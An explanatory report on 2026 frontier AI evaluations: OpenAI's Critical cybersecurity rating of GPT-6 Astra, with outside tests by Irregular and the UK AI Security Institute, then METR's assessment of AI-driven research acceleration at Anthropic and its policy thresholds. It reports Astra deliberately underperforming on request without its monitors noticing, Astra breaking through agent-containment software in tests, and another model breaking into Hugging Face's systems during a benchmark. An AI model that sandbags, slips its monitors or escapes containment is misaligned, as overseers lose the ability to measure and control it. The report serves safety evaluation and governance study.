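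A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, equipped with tools, can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. The second condition is that the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

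At the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company. At Critical, it also needs safeguards while it is developing the model, whether or not it plans a release. Until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for Critical, it must "halt further development".

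High and Critical are closer together than this difference in consequences suggests. OpenAI has said that High includes models that can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Critical therefore requires more than breaking into one well-protected product through an unknown flaw. The model must be able to do this to many such systems without help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish.

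The framework uses automated tests with preset "indicative thresholds" to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold, but OpenAI decides whether it has by judging all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no preset scores for Critical in cybersecurity, so an outsider checking that rating has to judge whether the evidence fits the definition's wording. The card does give such scores for biology. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, for example, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40.

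### How OpenAI reached its rating

On 7 August, OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule this out. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

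Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a hacking benchmark. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical rating, the company paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September but limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defensive work to follow.

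It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework calls for. OpenAI stopped only part of its work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. But until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, so the halt clause may not strictly have applied. The 2025 framework also said OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The September announcement used the 2025 definition of the threshold.

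### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's announcement says Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser-engine flaws on which Kimi K3 had scored 32% in the government institutes' test. This is one of the least informative results in the announcement, because OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts lets the model run its own code on the target. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in its training data. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

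OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this version, still much higher than Sol, while using far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also discovered and exploited two previously unreported flaws. On ExploitGym, which gives no credit for partial progress, Astra scored 42.4%. OpenAI reported 33.7% for Sol in July, but it has since changed the test environment and removed the time limit, so the scores are not directly comparable.

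In another internal test, Sandbox Bench, models try to break through software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own agents. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. All but one of the vulnerabilities involved were zero-days. OpenAI does not rely on any of these programs as its only layer of protection, so the result does not mean Astra could have escaped OpenAI's systems.

The expert-led tests are closer to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the core of an operating system using previously unknown flaws. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

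After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser that also escaped the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains a compromised web page. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. GPT-5.5 had never got that far in OpenAI's similar campaigns in the spring.

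OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system, because their users might still be exposed. It reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm them. Until they do so publicly, the strongest evidence for the rating depends on OpenAI's own account.

### Irregular's tests

Irregular tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published a summary in the system card. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says the firm "worked with OpenAI" and thanks it for its commitment to testing. The paper does not say whether OpenAI paid for the work, but Irregular has a commercial interest in good relations with the developers that buy its tests.

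| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
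| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and Irregular plants no flaws in them. Some challenges require the model to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic set-up. CyScenarioBench tests models on longer attacks that require planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, compared with 6 for Sol. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

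FrontierCyber's difficulty labels are predictions, and they did not match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The seven Elite challenges are also too few to show much about a model's upper limit, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

A more important limit is that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one case, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. Astra's attack on a widely used database system was more serious, because anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network could have used the attack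 to run commands on it.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra defeated both a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This may not conflict with Irregular's results, because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, dozens of helper agents and more than a day on a single target, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. The two companies may also define "hardened" differently. If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra can sometimes defeat such targets, though its failures in Irregular's tests suggest that it cannot do so routinely.

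### Zero Energy

AISI tested a different ability, attacking a whole company network. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted way in, so any route a model found was one the builders had not meant to leave open. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers had worked through the likely threats and had its security design reviewed.

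AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency responsible for defending against cyberattacks, reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices.

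AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released in November:

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, counting only the use of the model. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

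With so few runs, the true success rates could be well below 100%. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a rate as low as about 74%, and eleven in eleven with about 72%. GPT-6 Astra's figure also leaves out runs that did not finish, which would overstate its success rate if the model was stuck when those runs ended. Even so, the difference from Sol is far too large to be due to chance, unless AISI gave Sol very few attempts.

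Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. This suggests the models were doing some original research, although security experts may already know methods that are new to AISI's ranges.

Three features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a setup error that granted extra access at the start. The error matters less if that access resembled a stolen employee password, which a real attacker could often get. If it let the models skip one of the network's main defences, the test was considerably easier than AISI had intended.

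### Does the evidence meet the definition?

OpenAI does not specify which of the two conditions Astra meets. Its plain-language summary is closer to the zero-day condition but looser than the framework. The summary describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", which could still allow a person to intervene quite often. The framework requires exploits of all severity levels, in critical systems, with no human intervention.

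Good evidence supports most parts of the zero-day condition. OpenAI and Irregular both report working exploits for previously unknown flaws. These flaws ranged in severity from one that let a phone app alter text messages without permission to others that gave an attacker control of a database server or a whole computer. OpenAI's experts stepped in once, when they noticed that the browser build lacked some protections, but their intervention made Astra's task harder and did not help it with the solution.

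OpenAI's evidence is weakest on the requirement for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It describes in detail only the exploits against one browser and one operating system. Astra also exploited flaws in browser engines, software used to contain agents, phones and databases, but several of these targets lacked their normal protections or were only one layer of a larger defence. The framework does not specify how many systems are enough or which ones are critical. Browsers and operating systems run in almost every hospital, bank and government office, so it is reasonable to count them as critical. A strict reader could still accept every result and conclude that OpenAI had not shown that Astra could defeat more than a few hardened systems.

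In September there was less evidence that the novel-attack condition was met. The 59% that Irregular reported for Astra on long attack scenarios showed that it could carry an attack through many stages, but the scenarios did not test it against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy provided much of the missing evidence. Its network had strong security controls, the models worked without human help, and nobody had prepared a route for them to discover. However, the models started with extra access, which weakens the claim that they carried out the attack from end to end, and the network had no defenders, which weakens the claim that the target was hardened.

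AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. This conclusion is reasonable, though Zero Energy is a single network and AISI did not separately test every part of the definition. The evidence for each condition is incomplete but strong, and a model needs to meet only one. Applying the Critical rating was the cautious choice, because rating a Critical model as High would have left it with weaker safeguards.

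OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold three months before AISI published results that confirmed the rating. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate. A Critical rating can advertise a powerful model, but its drawbacks for OpenAI included a delay and safeguards that the company expected to interrupt some legitimate work.

The case therefore gives little indication of what would happen if OpenAI rated a model below Critical and an outside evaluator disagreed. Such disputes may become harder to settle. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on a test, could do so without its monitors detecting it. This makes low scores less reassuring, including those OpenAI used to place Astra below Critical in biology. It doesn't cast doubt on the cyber rating, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by doing badly.

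### What a defended network would add

On a live company network, people and software look for intruders and can cut off a compromised machine, cancel stolen passwords and close the route an attacker used. Zero Energy tested whether the models could find a way through a static network, where no one was trying to stop them. In the median run, defenders would have had more than 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra and almost two days to notice GPT-6 Astra.

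Irregular's evasion tests are a reason to think this would matter. Astra was much better than Sol at finding flaws and carrying out long attacks, but no better at evasion, where it succeeded about half the time. The evasion tasks were short, so they do not show how long the model would last against an alert security team. Its ability to hide may have improved more slowly than its ability to break in. But a company with poor monitoring might offer little more resistance than Zero Energy did.

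An attacker using the public version would also have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A 91.5% refusal rate would not by itself stop an attacker who keeps trying, so much depends on whether OpenAI notices the attempts and blocks the account.

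### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post addressed to all organisations, not only those that run critical services. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. The NCSC's endorsement is not a further independent check, because the agency had reviewed the range's design and, like AISI, is part of the British government.

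A week earlier, the agency had already reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Astra was released that month, but the NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. These incidents are therefore not evidence that anyone was using Astra's most advanced capabilities.

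Quick updates and less exposure to the internet should help against attacks of that kind. They offer less protection against a model that can find its own zero-days, because no update exists for a flaw that nobody has reported. Zero Energy already followed many recommended practices, and both Astra models still got through it. Organisations facing an attacker who has a similar model without working safeguards would also need to detect intruders quickly and limit how far they could spread, defences that AISI's test left out.

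## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Research acceleration is how many times faster a company's AI capabilities are improving than in an earlier period. Most of the evidence for it is in the company's own records, so nobody can check it the way AISI could check OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra, by giving the model a network to attack. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

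### What METR saw

METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use, and the computing power used to train models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a list by METR that also includes measurements from the main stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results.

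METR saw scores for unreleased models but lacked unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It was therefore mostly analysing Anthropic's own measurements. If Anthropic had tested its newer models with better prompts or larger budgets than its older ones, some of the apparent acceleration would be due to better elicitation.

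Anthropic invited METR while preparing to go public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. During the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic had mixed interests in the result, since fast progress may attract investors but also strengthens the case for regulation.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. About halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the division remains unverified.

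### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Any one benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track years of progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds an index of AI prices, gives another reason to combine benchmarks: no benchmark has a score for every model.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark results in coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). It uses item response theory, the method CAISI used to compare Chinese and American models. In the simplest form of the method, a model of ability θ is expected to score σ(θ − δ) on a benchmark of difficulty δ, where σ is again the S-shaped function.

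Some invented scores show how this puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | Not tested | 73% |

The formula makes θ − δ equal to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, about 2 for 88%, −1 for 27% and 1 for 73%. If model A's ability is set at 0, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 0 and model B's ability is 2. Model B's ability is one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. Model C's ability is one unit above that difficulty, so it is 4. With real data, the results of many models and benchmarks never agree exactly, so the method finds the values that fit best.

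The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If models A and B received those two scores, each unit of ability would equal 10 points and model C would score 170. A score of 170 has no meaning outside the index, whereas a time horizon is a number of hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for being able to combine so many benchmarks.

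Anthropic's internal version of the index is called AECI. It includes models that Anthropic has not released, which outsiders cannot score.

### From two slopes to one number

METR compared the growth of AECI scores since October 2025 with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose an imaginary developer's best models had these scores:

| Date | Best score |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 120 |
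| October 2025 | 139 |
| October 2026 | 162 |

The score rose by 19 points in the first 19 months, or 1 point a month, and then by 23 points in 12 months, or about 1.9 points a month. The acceleration is the ratio of the two rates, 1.9. A real analysis fits lines through the scores of many models instead of joining three points.

The scale's unit is arbitrary, but doubling every score would double both rates and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio does depend on the spacing of the scores. Comparing the rates this way assumes that a rise from 120 to 139 is as much progress as a rise from 143 to 162, and nothing outside the index guarantees that. *Messier* (2026) built a capability scale from a separate collection of agents' test results and compared it with ECI for 74 models. The rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is some independent evidence for ECI's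 ranking of the models, but it doesn't show that the distances between their scores are right.

The middle score, from October 2025, matters most because raising it makes the first slope steeper and the second one flatter. If it were 142 instead of 139, the earlier growth would be 22 points and the later growth 20, and the acceleration would fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

Three data points are also too few to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. The imaginary developer could also have reached 162 by gaining 11 points at once from one unusually good model and then continuing at the old rate of 12 points a year. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and Mowshowitz argues that these models rule out a single jump. They do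 make it less likely, but a year of data from one company includes few major models.

### The estimates

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within METR's main analysis. Changing the analysis itself moves the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to notice, so the public benchmark data alone do not establish a doubling. METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff on the project shared that judgement. METR also calculated a similar figure, 1.97, from an indicator in a private Anthropic report.

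Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. The first is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, as if the October 2025 model in the example had scored 139 when it should have scored 142. Some of the apparent growth since then would be a correction, and 1.9 would be too high. The second is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The rivals' scores would then exaggerate their models' ability, and including them could distort the trend, so 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

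New tests could help decide between these readings. Rerunning Anthropic's 2025 models with current prompts and tools would show whether their original scores were too low. Testing every developer's models on unpublished tasks would help show whose scores depend on familiarity with the benchmarks.

The timing of an earlier advance may also have contributed to the gap. Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated across the industry by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Three of its four measures, including ECI and METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. Both dates fall within METR's reference period,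 so that period includes some of the speed-up, and the industry had longer to benefit from it than Anthropic did. If this made the industry's earlier rate of progress faster, its acceleration since October 2025 would be lower.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate, and the 80% applies to the extra speed, then without AI's contribution it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

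METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute was the most obvious alternative explanation, since a company can usually get a better model by training a larger one on more chips. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. The 80% figure therefore applies to why progress was still fast in October 2026, not to the whole year.

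There is little public evidence for the 80% figure. EconoTimes notes in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report.

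Cotra's own calculation shows how large AI's contribution to research would have to be. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on improvements in software, such as better algorithms, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. Write *c* for the old growth rate of training compute and *s* for the old growth rate from software, both on a logarithmic scale, so that overall progress was *c* + *s*. If overall progress doubles while *c* stays the same, software must now contribute 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, and its growth has sped up by a factor of

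$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

This factor is 3 if compute used to contribute as much as software, and 2.5 if it contributed half as much. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 on reasonable assumptions, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With no extra compute for experiments, progressing two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times as much, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, but people's impressions of their own productivity only weakly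 support such a rough estimate.

The assumption about experiment compute may not hold. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because otherwise they cannot test their additional ideas. Compute for experiments can grow even if compute for training the final models stays on its old trend, so METR's finding about training compute does not rule out this explanation.

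Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is compute for research and development. Suppose AI multiplies labour by four. With *C* unchanged, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also quadruples *C*, progress becomes four times as fast, and labour is responsible for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that fraction to METR's 80% would leave 44% for AI's contribution to labour, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

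How far this conflicts with METR's estimate depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic provides more compute only because AI has given its researchers more experiments worth running, AI is indirectly responsible for that part of the acceleration too. Even so, if the extra compute is essential, limiting it would slow Anthropic's research considerably, however good its AI assistants were. Growth in compute would also reduce the labour speed-up that Cotra's calculation requires. For software to progress 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to increase 6.25-fold if compute stayed fixed, but only 2.5-fold if compute grew by the same factor.

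METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully on their own, to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Until then, most of the gain has to come from people using AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results faster.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, because details of how a leading company improves its algorithms would help its competitors. Those details would also help outsiders judge whether METR was right.

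METR was free to publish its most general conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gave no acceleration figures for individual stages of training and no estimates of AI's share in each stage. The conclusions therefore differ in how far readers can assess them:

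| Conclusion | What readers can assess | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend, its interval and the effect of other analysis choices | Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled | The AECI results | Estimates of algorithmic progress and other internal measures |
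| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | General arguments such as Cotra's and Tadepalli's | METR's reasons for the estimate |
| No obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year | Very little | The analysis of bottlenecks and the internal forecasts |

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure about them. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached 1.5 or 60%.

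There are some reasons to trust METR's reading. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming its own prediction. METR also publicly criticised the redactions, despite noting that this could affect its future access to AI companies. It could still have made an honest mistake in interpreting the evidence, which other researchers would normally look for by checking the data.

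### Why the estimate could be too low or too high

Bot Mutiny lists several of METR's reasons for doubt. The true acceleration could be higher if research is closer to being automated than it appears. It could be lower if factors other than AI contributed more than METR thought, or if the reference period was unusually slow for Anthropic. A slow reference period would inflate the ratio even if recent progress were measured perfectly. For example, if the imaginary developer had gained 24 points instead of 19 between March 2024 and October 2025, the same 23 points in the following year would be an acceleration of only 1.5.

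Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the most recent scores the least reliable. On a benchmark like those in the example, a rise from 97% to 98% adds 4.2 points to a model's index score, compared with 0.4 for a rise from 50% to 51%. A few faulty questions can therefore make an excellent model look much weaker than it is. Taking 4 points off the imaginary developer's last score would reduce its acceleration from 1.9 to 1.6. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of such errors, but less so as scores on more of them approach 100%. Faulty questions that no model can answer would make METR's estimate too low, while chance successes near the top of the scale could make it too high.

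METR's conclusion also covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually an answer that a program can check. Developers can train models on such tasks more easily because the program's checks provide a training signal. Models may be improving more slowly at work that requires choosing a goal, coordinating with other people or judging an unclear result, and METR is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to broader ability. Much of AI research is this kind of work, including the open-ended problem on which Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success.

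## Whether Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research has been passed

Anthropic's safety framework sets a capability threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress, almost exactly the speedup METR estimated. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached this threshold. In November it wrote that it might reach it imminently, and METR replied in effect that Anthropic had plausibly done so by July. Ajeya Cotra argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The evidence makes that plausible, but the answer depends on which earlier rate of progress should be the baseline, and the policy's wording leaves room for disagreement.

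### What the threshold requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because models are probably strongest there.

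Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also consider it met in the case of "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. An extended rate is one that lasted for at least three generations of models.
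- **Cause.** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is substantially responsible, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together multiply "effective" compute by 9. At double that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year. If scores on a capability index rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, METR's main estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup corresponds to a factor of 9^1.9, or about 65. Its estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup for models from all developers corresponds to about 22.

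Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times. It first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024, then split it into two levels in March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 version referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, and Anthropic clarified that wording in April after readers found it unclear.

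The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them, but new ideas have become harder to find, so overall progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic decided that this would not count as passing the threshold, which is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI at an increasing rate. It conceded that the threshold had been difficult to define in practice.

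Anthropic made this change one week before 15 July, the assessment date for its next risk report. The change probably didn't decide the outcome, though the timing looks convenient. It excluded the case of steady or slowing progress, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

METR refers to Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Anthropic's policy defines no separate threshold by that name. In it, Anthropic says only that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. METR therefore apparently means the threshold of a doubling in the speed of research. The name fits because research could become twice as fast well before models could do all of it, and before catastrophe became likely.

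### What Anthropic would have to do

Anthropic's policy has no general requirement to halt development, whereas OpenAI's framework requires a halt at its Critical threshold. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

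At the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans to:

- run ambitious security research projects, which it had already launched by April 2026
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for problems in the logs
- assess its models' alignment systematically
- become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme
- publish risk reports that at least one disinterested outside expert has reviewed.

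The industry recommendations are much stricter. They include protecting models from well-resourced attackers and preventing a developer's own staff, up to the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally.

The policy requires a delay in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until it has matched their precautions. Both conditions would be hard to establish, because Anthropic would need to know a good deal about its rivals' unreleased models.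 In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

The most definite consequence of crossing the threshold is that any risk report covering models past it must have a full external review if redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewers would see nearly everything, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. But Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold, so it would avoid this requirement if it judged that research was 1.9 times as fast rather than twice as fast.

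The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of its eleven-week assessment.

### The February report and its staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic's models did so well on most of its tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

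The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 participants answered "unlikely", the lowest option, defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

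That was wrong because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* gives the correct result as fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer.

The design of the question is a bigger problem than the miscount. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even sixteen matching answers could not have shown that the risk was very low. Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers suggested higher risk, so the follow-up could lower the estimate but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

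The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its introduction told employees that their answers would help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical, because of its own randomised trials with software developers, that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

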